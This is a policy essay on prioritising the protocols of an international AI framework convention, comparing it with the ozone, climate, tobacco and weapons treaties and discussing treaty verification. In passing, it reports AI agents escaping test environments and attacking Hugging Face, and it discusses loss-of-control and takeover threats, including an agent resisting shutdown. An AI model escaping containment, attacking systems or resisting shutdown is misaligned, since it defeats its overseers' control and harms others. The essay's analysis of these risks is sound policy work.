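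A country that builds a dangerous AI system gets most of the economic and military advantage, while everyone shares the danger. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if a catastrophe killed people at the same rate everywhere, a government that counted only American lives would ignore about 96% of the deaths. Still, countries' interests overlap more on loss of control than on weapons, because a government may gain from a cyberweapon aimed at a rival, but none gains from an AI system it cannot stop.

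The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and the main model involved had not been released. Singapore and the Nordic-led declaration both emphasize testing before deployment, but a treaty that addresses loss of control would also need rules for what happens inside developers' laboratories, which other governments now have no right to inspect.

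## Whether weaponization and loss of control should come first

Rules for what happens inside developers' laboratories would be hard to negotiate, and few governments could work on them and eight other protocols at once. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. A foreign ministry with two people who understand the subject can perhaps follow one set of talks properly. Cass-Beggs and colleagues think states can pursue several agreements in parallel, but whichever protocol comes first will get most of the attention, and the others may wait for years.

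### Severity without likelihood

The argument for putting weaponization and loss of control first starts from the CIGI chart, which plots risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A self-driving car can kill only a few people at a time, while weaponization and an uncontrolled superintelligence could do extreme harm to the whole world. But the same paper defines risk as likelihood times severity, and the chart has no axis for likelihood, so by that definition it ranks harms rather than risks.

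Uncertainty about the probability of a catastrophe matters less when the catastrophe would be vastly larger than the other harms. If ordinary AI failures were certain to kill 10,000 people a year and a catastrophe would kill one billion, the catastrophe would cause more expected deaths as long as its annual probability was above 1 in 100,000. Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction could be a hundred times too high and the catastrophe would still come first.

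But treaties should be compared by how much harm they would prevent. If one treaty could prevent half of the ordinary deaths, and another could cut the chance of catastrophe by only a hundredth, the break-even point would rise fiftyfold, to 1 in 2,000 a year. Hinton's figure is still above that, but one ten times lower might not be. Anyone who doubts that states could enforce a safety protocol therefore has a reasonable case for starting with other threats. A count of deaths also leaves out harms such as the wrongful refusal of a loan or a pension, and there is no agreed way to weigh these against lives.

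Severity is even less help in choosing between catastrophes. A dictatorship that nobody could remove, or a war between automated armies, might also ruin billions of lives, so the order would depend on likelihoods that nobody can estimate well. Cass-Beggs and colleagues add that people must avoid a catastrophe to enjoy AI's benefits and make lasting decisions about its future. That is true, but it supports a protocol on concentrated power just as well, because people living under a permanent dictatorship could not make those decisions either.

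### Nearness and permanence

The proposal's next reason is that the danger could be only a few years away. By that measure alone, harms that are already happening are more urgent than a danger that might arrive in 2028. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an estimate that people have used AI to turn pictures of 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries into sexualized fakes.

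The case for putting weaponization and loss of control first depends on the harm being both near and permanent. A parliament can repeal a bad law on automated welfare decisions and compensate the people it hurt, but it cannot undo a pandemic or, in the worst case, regain control of an AI system that has taken over its institutions. Many present harms, including the deaths that bereaved families blame on chatbots, are permanent for the victims but leave society able to correct its mistakes. This is the best reason for treating the two threats differently, though it applies only to their extreme forms, since a cyber attack that closes a government office for a week is no more permanent than a biased hiring tool.

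The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to decide well but may lose the chance to act while waiting for it. People usually cite this in favour of acting early on loss of control, but it also applies to jobs. According to the United Nations transcript of the panel's July briefing, Bengio said that studies of AI's effect on work take one or two years, during which the technology moves on.

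### Whether rivals want the same thing

Cass-Beggs and colleagues also argue from a shared interest in avoiding mass death. That interest applies to loss of control too, but it is weaker while a system is still being developed and looks like an advantage. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to slow down. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reported that President Trump has called AI risks a "hoax".

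Weaponization is several problems, and rival states share an interest in preventing only some of them. A contagious pathogen could reach the country that released it, so even hostile governments have reason to keep one away from terrorists. But cyber attacks can be aimed at chosen targets, so a state with strong cyber forces gains from better tools and may tolerate a criminal gang that attacks only foreigners. Governments could probably agree to keep these tools from gangs, but not to take them away from their own armies.

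If negotiators started with the threats that are easiest to agree on, they would take up biological misuse and loss of control first and state cyberweapons much later. That order fits poorly with the CIGI proposal, which puts all three in one protocol. It would also put biology ahead of cyber attacks, although the evidence of dangerous ability is stronger for cyber attacks.

### The other candidates

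Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede in a footnote that weaponization and loss of control are not the only possible global catastrophes, and name three more: a sudden collapse of systems that have come to depend on AI, a gradual process in which AI outcompetes people, and a future in which AI shapes human beliefs so strongly that civilization stops developing. They chose their two threats as "particularly clear and important", which is weaker than calling them the largest. The table shows how their proposal treats the other main candidates for priority. The last column is a judgement that does not come from the proposal.

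| Danger | Place in the CIGI proposal | Could it be permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Protocol E | Yes, if nobody can remove the rulers |
| AI in war | Protocol G | Yes, if a war becomes nuclear |
| Sudden failure of systems that depend on AI | Footnote | Probably not, though many could die |
| Gradual displacement of human decisions | Footnote | Yes, if people lose the skills or power to take over again |
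| Job loss | On the chart; protocol C could soften the effects | Mostly not |
| Present harms to rights | Several on the chart; protocol F covers manipulation | For many victims, but not for society |

Concentration of power has the strongest claim to equal priority with weaponization and loss of control. The paper itself warns that regimes with AI surveillance may prove impossible to dislodge, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota later treated a small faction seizing a superintelligence as one of their main fears. According to the panel, private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and only 13 such models came from outside the United States and China. Bengio told reporters that other countries will soon catch up if progress levels off, but that if it continues exponentially, the gap will probably grow and AI could become a tool of domination. Concentration of power and loss of control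 are therefore both worst if progress stays exponential, and slowing the fastest developers might reduce both.

A safety protocol could also make the concentration of power worse. Licences, a single joint laboratory and a council with a veto over new systems would all leave fewer people in charge of AI. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, made a general version of this argument at the General Assembly, saying that government control of AI innovation lets some people limit what everyone else can create (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). The fix is to negotiate limits on the council's power in the safety protocol, because the council might not want them by the time protocol E was ready.

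AI in war poses a different danger. Armies may hand decisions to AI because they fear reacting more slowly than the enemy, and a war could then escalate before any commander understood it, which Cass-Beggs and colleagues call a "flash war". Armed forces already use AI, so this danger is at least as near as loss of control. The main argument for leaving military AI until later is that states have been discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere since 2014, and that bringing armies into the first protocol could drive away the strongest military powers. However, the panel's mandate bars it from studying military AI, so governments lack a shared scientific account of it.

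The safety protocol does not fully cover two of the three catastrophes in the footnote, sudden collapse and gradual displacement. If hospitals, ports and banks in forty countries all ran on the same model, a faulty update could make them all fail at once, even if each use were safe enough to need no licence. In gradual displacement, a bank that lets AI approve its loans can return to human staff at first, but not after the last experienced loan officer has retired. Cass-Beggs and colleagues count this as another route to loss of control, but their four tiers assess types of system, and displacement can happen without any single system being dangerous. The panel also warns that tests of one agent cannot detect risks that arise when many agents interact. States could partly address these risks, mostly through national law, by requiring essential services to keep backups and human staff.

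Singapore lists upheaval as a third risk beside misuse and loss of control, and job loss is the main economic part of it. The evidence is mixed. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel takes the contrast as a sign that institutions matter, which suggests that governments can do much about jobs on their own. They can do less on their own about lost revenue. A country that relies on taxing wages could lose its tax base to a foreign AI company, and it would need some international agreement to get a share back.

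Liz Orembo, who works on AI policy in Kenya and at the institute Research ICT Africa, makes the best case for putting present harms to rights first. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes the risks of a model's abilities from the risks of its deployment. A credit-scoring system may shut informal workers out of finance, and a welfare system may offer no way to appeal its decisions. The underlying model could pass every frontier safety test and still cause these harms, because they depend on the institution that uses it.

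A national law can create a right of appeal without a treaty. But the panel says most countries depend on AI systems they cannot inspect or audit. A treaty could help with that, and it could also improve protection against weaponization. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and an attacker could exploit this. Testing in Swahili or Bengali would therefore help both the people who speak those languages and the governments worried about biological weapons.

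### The UN panel and expert opinion

The UN panel's preliminary report does not settle whether weaponization and loss of control should come first. It warns that the gap between AI's abilities and people's methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It gives at least as much space to disinformation, inequality, surveillance and harm to children. On biological weapons, it finds that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but lists the extent of the risk among the questions science cannot yet answer with confidence.

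The UN scientific panel deliberately avoids policy recommendations, so ranking the threats for a treaty would be outside its role. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, objects that deciding what counts as a risk is already political. He is right that some selection is unavoidable, but two governments that accept the panel's account of the evidence can still argue about what they value without also arguing about the facts.

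In September 2026 three members warned against apocalyptic language after reporters asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Joëlle Barral, also an executive at Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa complained that the debate offers only two positions, that killer robots are coming or that AI hardly matters. Bengio wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about.

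Bengio also asked for a global discussion of how severe the risks are, so sceptics cannot take the warning as a judgment that the danger is small. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that, as the General Assembly opened, the panel published its account of how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. A treaty's preamble could easily treat a forecast of extinction as an established finding, and the warning counts against doing so.

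Researchers don't single out the two threats either. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Of those who answered the relevant question, 73% thought that dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same share thought this about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 86% thought it about false information. The survey measured concern, not what a treaty should cover first, and it predates the incidents of 2026. Still, it gives little support to a protocol on weaponization that leaves concentrated power for later.

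### What governments worry about

In her interview with Goldberg, Dwan recalls that Western governments and civil society groups first treated AI as a human rights issue, while many developing countries wanted to talk about access, skills and growth. Neither group started with catastrophic risk. The 2008 financial crisis and then the pandemic had set back the developing countries, and AI looked like a way to recover. When safety came up in the talks on the Global Digital Compact, some of these countries feared a repeat of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a few states keep nuclear weapons and bars the other parties from having them.

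The same concerns came up in the Assembly in September 2026, when 128 delegations mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, rejected a risk-first approach most bluntly, saying, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Bangladesh warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but did not want a slowdown to become "a new form of gatekeeping".

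Income explains only part of this. Trump, who leads the richest AI power, is more dismissive of catastrophic risk than Pakistan is. Low interest in catastrophe may also reflect a lack of time and staff. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) write in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that policymakers in Asia and the Pacific are so busy keeping pace with foreign technology that the region has hardly discussed catastrophic risk. Rich countries have the reverse problem. Researchers in California, for example, know a great deal about deceptive models but much less about a failed welfare system in Nairobi. According to Orembo, Costa Rica's science minister said at the Geneva dialogue that concentrated AI infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about AI's risks.

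### What could change the order

Those who want to put weaponization and loss of control first should rank biological misuse lower if a large laboratory trial with the models of late 2026 finds that AI helps neither novices nor trained biologists. They should rank loss of control lower if independent evaluators show that a safeguard keeps working as models become much stronger, or if AI progress levels off, which Bengio considers possible. Signs that a government or company was using frontier AI to escape control by elections or courts would be a reason to rank concentration of power first.

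Conversely, a clear positive result in the same trial should persuade people who regard AI-made pandemics as speculation. So should an agent that, outside a test, survives its developer's attempts to shut it down. An incident that did serious damage in a developing country might change more votes in the General Assembly than either, since it would show governments there that frontier AI can hurt people who never had access to it.

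Governments that accept the danger but distrust the proposed remedy will need more than better evidence. They would need votes on the council, help with testing foreign models, and a protocol on access that opens for signature on the same day as the one on safety. Pakistan's statement suggests that such a bargain is possible. But the safety protocol would then have to wait until both negotiations had finished, unless states set a date after which it could go ahead alone.

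## What earlier framework conventions achieved, and how fast

If the safety protocol has to wait for other negotiations, the wait could be short or very long. Earlier regimes on the ozone layer, the climate, tobacco and conventional weapons each began with a parent treaty, and states added protocols later. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was the quickest, coming two and a half years after its parent treaty, while the ban on blinding lasers came fifteen years after the conventional weapons treaty.

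In *The Framework Convention/Protocol Approach*, a 1999 briefing for the World Health Organization (WHO), the American lawyer Daniel Bodansky explained why the method should work. States can start on a problem before they agree what to do about it, or even that it exists. Their regular meetings and shared research may then win over reluctant governments and make stronger commitments more likely. Matz-Lück, by contrast, expects the original stalemate to continue. The ozone talks went much as Bodansky describes, while the talks on autonomous weapons look more like Matz-Lück's account.

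### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. By the early 1980s governments were negotiating limits but could not agree on their form. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans and wanted others to do the same. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have let its factories increase production. In March 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention, which set no limit on any chemical and required parties only to take "appropriate measures", cooperate on research and exchange information. But the same conference called for new talks on a protocol, with a target date of 1987.

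Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on schedule, in September 1987. It required rich countries to halve their consumption of five CFCs by 1999 and to freeze their consumption of three halons, gases used in fire extinguishers.

Halving turned out to be far too little, and the protocol's adjustment procedure let the parties correct this quickly. For a chemical the protocol already covers, they can change the size or date of the cuts at a regular meeting, by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. The change binds every party about six months later without ratification, even those that voted against it. Only adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state must ratify. In 1990 the parties decided that rich countries would phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the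 date to 1996.

The protocol also used trade limits to discourage countries from staying out. Parties had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside it, then stop selling to them, and later refuse their products, such as refrigerators, that contained CFCs. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 they could draw on a fund that paid the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Donors set the fund at $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. Both joined within two years.

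Every UN member is now a party to the Montreal Protocol, and they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Some economists doubt that the treaty caused all of this. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that governments would have made the early cuts anyway, for their own benefit, and that the protocol mostly recorded them. That may well be true of the United States in the 1980s. But it doesn't explain well why countries with few CFC factories and little money gave up the gases in the following decades, when the trade rules and the fund gave them new reasons to do so.

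### The climate

The 1992 climate convention was almost as vague at first. According to OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*, its objective is to stabilize greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate, and parties must report their emissions and take measures to reduce them. The convention has 198 parties.

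The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets, but only for rich countries, which were to cut emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. China and India had no targets. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target. The countries that stayed in met their targets as a group, helped by the collapse of Soviet-era industry after 1990, but global emissions kept rising.

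States designed the Paris Agreement, in effect a protocol, to avoid this membership problem. They adopted it in December 2015, and it entered into force in November 2016 (The Brussels Times, *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter*, 2026). Eleven months is unusually fast for a treaty with nearly every country in it, but the trade-off was weaker obligations. Each government chooses its own target and is legally required to submit it and report on it, but not to meet it.

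The results fall well short of the objective. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about 50% more than in 1990, according to the latest UN Environment Programme figures.

| Change in emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to keep the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible | −18% | −45% |
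| Expected if countries fully carry out their latest pledges | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |

A UN agency projects that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, down from the 3 to 3.5°C it expected when states adopted the Paris Agreement. Part of the drop is due to cheap solar power, which owes a lot to German and Chinese subsidies that no treaty required.

The climate parties have never agreed on voting rules, so they decide by consensus. Their November 2026 conference in Antalya ran almost 50 hours over time and ended without its main political decision, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that rejected a draft that did not mention fossil fuels. Ambitious governments can therefore use a consensus rule too, but only to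 block decisions. 1news.az's *COP31 climate talks in Antalya collapse without agreement* notes that obligations from earlier summits still stand.

Wide membership has not proved permanent either. The US Senate approved the convention in 1992 with no votes against, OKDIARIO reports, and on 27 February 2027 the United States is due to become the first country to leave it. The convention's vague duties made it easy to join but did not stop the United States from leaving. In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, one of the UN report's co-authors says the UN's outlook is worse than last year's partly because of the US exit from the Paris Agreement, which took effect in January 2026.

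### Tobacco

The WHO's tobacco convention of 2003 is a hybrid convention in practice. Its article on taxes is loose, but others set exact requirements. Each party had to require health warnings on at least 30% of the main faces of every pack within three years, and ban tobacco advertising as far as its constitution allowed within five. The convention took effect in under two years and has 183 parties. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

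The first protocol, on smuggling, took much longer. States adopted it in November 2012, and it entered into force in September 2018. It requires licensing for manufacturers and a system for tracking packs. About 70 states have joined. The delay did relatively little harm to smokers and their governments because the parent treaty already contained the main health measures.

The WHO estimates that the share of adults who use tobacco fell from about a third in 2000 to a fifth in 2022, but researchers disagree about how much of that fall the treaty caused. In a 2019 BMJ study, Steven Hoffman and colleagues compared cigarette consumption in 71 countries before and after 2003 and found no sign that the convention had sped up the global decline. Consumption fell faster than the earlier trend in rich and European countries, but was higher than the trend predicted in poorer and Asian ones. In a 2017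 study of 126 countries, Shannon Gravely and colleagues found that smoking fell further where governments brought in more of the convention's key measures at full strength.

Both findings can be true if the measures work but ratification alone does not make a government adopt them. Governments could likewise ratify an AI convention that includes a duty to test frontier models and then fail to implement that duty.

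### Conventional weapons before AI

The parent text of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons mainly covers scope and procedure, and almost all the rules on weapons are in its protocols. States adopted the first three protocols together with the convention in 1980, so the useful measure of speed is how long states took to deal with a new weapon.

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took nine years to ban blinding lasers. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986, and in October 1995 the parties adopted a protocol that bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet used such lasers widely. The United States, which had been developing them, changed its policy only weeks before the protocol's adoption. Armies gave up little, since they could keep the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs.

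The ban on blinding laser weapons is the best precedent for banning a dangerous technology before anyone depends on it, but it is a limited precedent for AI. An engineer can usually tell whether a laser was designed to blind people, but developers train a general-purpose model for thousands of uses at once, and the model acquires dangerous abilities along with the others.

The convention has done less since. In 1996 its parties tightened the rules on landmines but could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, so supporters of a ban concluded their own treaty outside the convention the following year. They did the same for cluster munitions in 2008, as Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The convention's last new protocol, on unexploded munitions, dates from 2003.

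### What states agreed on autonomous weapons in 2026

Governments put autonomous weapons on the convention's agenda in 2013 and held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal expert group followed, and in 2023 the parties told it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

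The group met for 30 days over three years. Its final session ran into the early hours of 5 September 2026 and ended with a report that all the states present accepted. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, lists what the elements cover:

- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon;
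- confirmation that international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies to these weapons, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement for human judgement and control, so that their use complies with the law;
- measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, based on an understanding of its likely effects;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

This was an agreement on content for a possible future text. It bound nobody and did not start treaty negotiations. The group recommended that the review conference in November endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

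The elements also covered less than earlier drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable and explainable. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, retelling a Washington Post investigation, adds that the two countries deleted a provision for a person to check certain AI-chosen targets before a strike. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate made much the same complaint at the preparatory meeting a week later, saying that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute. Russia said at that meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

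By then 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, and 70 of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its 128. Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked the review conference to start those negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording of the decision through the last two days:

| When | What states would do |
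|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

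Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president also said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

The final decision, of 21 November, gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, says the path to a binding text "is still open" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026), and the decision's wording supports her. But it does not commit any state to accept a binding rule in 2028, and a single country can still block an agreement under the convention's consensus rule (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*,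 2026).

Another route is the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. It adopted its 2025 resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). In October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Those states could write their own treaty, as others did on landmines, but probably without several of the countries that are building the weapons.

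### The intervals compared

| Regime | Parent treaty adopted | Protocol adopted | Time between them | Protocol in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (Montreal) | March 1985 | September 1987 | 2 years 6 months | January 1989 |
| Climate (Kyoto) | May 1992 | December 1997 | 5 years 7 months | February 2005 |
| Climate (Paris) | May 1992 | December 2015 | 23 years 7 months | November 2016 |
| Tobacco (smuggling) | May 2003 | November 2012 | 9 years 6 months | September 2018 |
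| Conventional weapons (blinding lasers) | October 1980 | October 1995 | 15 years | July 1998 |
| Conventional weapons (autonomous weapons) | October 1980 | None | 12 years of talks so far | – |

The table makes the ozone process look somewhat faster than it was, because talks on the Vienna Convention had already taken about three years. It also makes the laser ban look somewhat slower, because nobody had asked for one in 1980. Even so, the Montreal Protocol was the only strong protocol adopted within three years of its parent treaty, and it took another fifteen months to enter into force.

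AI could change a great deal in such a period. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, has lately doubled about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow roughly 100-fold in two years (24 ÷ 3.6 = 6.7 doublings). The gap between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol was closer to 30 months, which would allow more growth. The next table also shows the slower pace of 2019 to 2025. Its first row assumes that parties to a Montreal-style protocol wait up to a year for their next meeting and six more months for an adjustment to take effect.

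| Interval | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One Montreal-style adjustment (18 months) | 32-fold | 6-fold |
| Two years | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| Vienna to Montreal (30 months) | 320-fold | 20-fold |
| Climate convention to Kyoto (67 months) | 400,000-fold | 760-fold |

The ozone problem changed much more slowly than AI does. If CFC production had grown by 5% a year, it would have risen by about 13% between Vienna and Montreal, and a limit drafted at the start of the talks would still have made sense at the end. An AI limit that named particular models or a fixed level of ability would probably be outdated after talks of that length. Even the adjustment procedure, the quickest in any of the four regimes, would be slow for updating AI limits. This is a good argument for letting a technical body revise thresholds between meetings, as Scholefield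 and colleagues propose.

The figures are a much weaker guide to danger. A hundredfold longer horizon does not make a model a hundred times as harmful, or as useful, given the slower growth Naam found on real work. The trend may also break. If it held for as long as the Kyoto talks lasted, today's horizon of 27 hours would grow to more than 5,000 years of full-time work, and nobody could set or grade such a task. A treaty could still be useful, because some duties, such as reporting a serious incident within 72 hours, would be as clear in 2030 as they are now, even as models improve.

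### Which explanations hold for AI

The usual explanation for the success on ozone starts with the small number of producers. A few chemical companies, with DuPont the largest, made most of the world's CFCs, so negotiators knew whose behaviour had to change. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from nearly every farm, factory and car. Frontier AI is much closer to CFCs in this respect, since a handful of companies develop it and two countries have most of the computing power. But the CFC producers were mostly in allied countries, whereas the leading AI companies are in rival ones, and developers of open-weight models follow only months behind. Having few producers is therefore a real advantage for a rule that has to work for a year or two, but a much weaker one for a permanent rule.

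Substitutes probably mattered more. DuPont said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them, and a company that sold the new chemicals could profit from a ban on the old ones. Cheap substitutes for coal arrived decades after the climate convention. Frontier AI has no similar substitute, because customers pay for the same general ability that makes a model dangerous. Some practices do have partial substitutes, such as offering a powerful model through a monitored service instead of publishing its weights. States should therefore find it easier to agree on how companies test, guard and release models than on limits on their capabilities.

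The importance of clear science to these treaties is often overstated. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before researchers had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The strongest evidence against CFCs came out in the following months and helped turn the agreed halving of CFCs into a phase-out, much as Bodansky's theory would predict. Climate change is harder for that theory to explain, because emissions kept rising after 1992 even as the science became steadily firmer. A lack of scientific agreement about AI is therefore no reason to delay a parent treaty, but better science alone will not produce strong protocols. Science helped with ozone because acting on it was affordable. AI also has no single quantity, like the thickness of the ozone layer, that everyone can monitor.

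Consensus rules explain part of the failure on autonomous weapons, because they turned an existing disagreement into a weak text. With a vote, the 70 parties that wanted negotiations could have started them in November, but they could not have made Russia or the United States ratify the result. When majorities went ahead alone on landmines and cluster munitions, they got treaties with clear rules, but the strongest military powers did not join.

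The ozone parties had a better arrangement, because they limited majority decisions to a narrow class of questions. A state that ratified the Montreal Protocol knew that others could outvote it on the timetable for a listed chemical but could not add a new chemical without its consent. An AI convention could likewise allow majority votes on testing methods and computing thresholds but require a state's consent to new prohibitions. States would have to write this rule into the treaty at the start, because once a consensus rule is in place, a government that expects others to outvote it on thresholds can block any change. Such a government might, however, refuse to join a treaty that allows these votes.

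## Whether compliance with an AI treaty could be checked

A government is more likely to accept thresholds set by majority vote if it can see that its rivals keep to them. Under a safety protocol, each party would gain by cheating while the others complied, because a model above the limit could put it ahead of them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. Asked in an interview about pausing dangerous AI development, the US vice president, JD Vance, said he did not know, because China might not pause too (quoted in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*).

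Checks can deter cheating without catching every violation. Suppose a government would gain 10 units by cheating unnoticed and lose 40 if caught. With a 20% chance of detection, its expected gain (0.8 × 10 = 8) equals its expected loss (0.2 × 40 = 8), so any higher chance should deter it. But if a single secret training run could bring a decisive lead, the gain would be far larger than 10, and a 20% chance of detection would no longer be enough. If the run could cause a catastrophe, inspectors would have to find it before it ends.

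### Lessons from three arms treaties

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines how earlier security agreements dealt with cheating. Under nuclear safeguards, a country without nuclear weapons declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check that none is missing. This works much less well at undeclared sites. Iran began a secret nuclear programme around the end of the 1990s, and an Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002. Inspectors then found Iran in breach of its obligations, but the IAEA could only report this to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions.

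The 2015 Iran nuclear deal broke down even though its inspections worked. Iran accepted closer inspections and the IAEA confirmed that it was complying, but the United States left the deal in 2018, partly because it did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran gradually stopped complying as American sanctions returned.

The Chemical Weapons Convention adds a way to look for undeclared sites. Its inspectors routinely visit declared facilities, and any member can also request a "challenge inspection" of another member. The inspection can begin at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse it, though a three-quarters vote of the treaty's 41-member council can stop it. In the convention's first 25 years, no government requested one. An accuser risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and may face a counter-accusation.

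Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. Inspectors kept finding traces of chemicals and activities that Syria had not declared, and Syrian forces went on using chemical weapons. The convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria from stronger measures.

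The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of its three depositary governments, ran a secret weapons programme called Biopreparat from 1973 to 1991. The programme employed more than 50,000 people and produced weaponised anthrax and smallpox. Western governments learned its scale only after two senior scientists defected, one in 1989 and one in 1992. States later negotiated an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials worried that inspections could expose companies' secrets and argued that a state could still cheat at sites it did not have to declare.

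In both Iran and the Soviet Union, insiders revealed what official checks had missed. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the few methods of checking an AI treaty that states could use now. But tens of thousands of employees at the Soviet Union's Biopreparat kept its secret for 16 years, which suggests that states should not rely on such programmes.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

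Many proposals for AI treaties borrow from nuclear safeguards. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, and the same differences between AI and nuclear technology recur in them.

AI models are software, so a thief can copy one and leave the original intact, whereas removing uranium from a store reduces the stock. AI is also mostly civilian, and a data centre that runs models for customers can also be used to train a prohibited one. Private companies, rather than governments, do most of the work on AI.

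Progress in training methods would also make compliance harder to check. It keeps reducing the computing power needed for a given AI ability, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. By contrast, the IAEA has for decades used the same figure, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the rough amount needed for a bomb.

Arms inspectors could also measure physical differences between weapons, but no instrument can measure whether an AI model is dangerous. Under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that they did so by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off.

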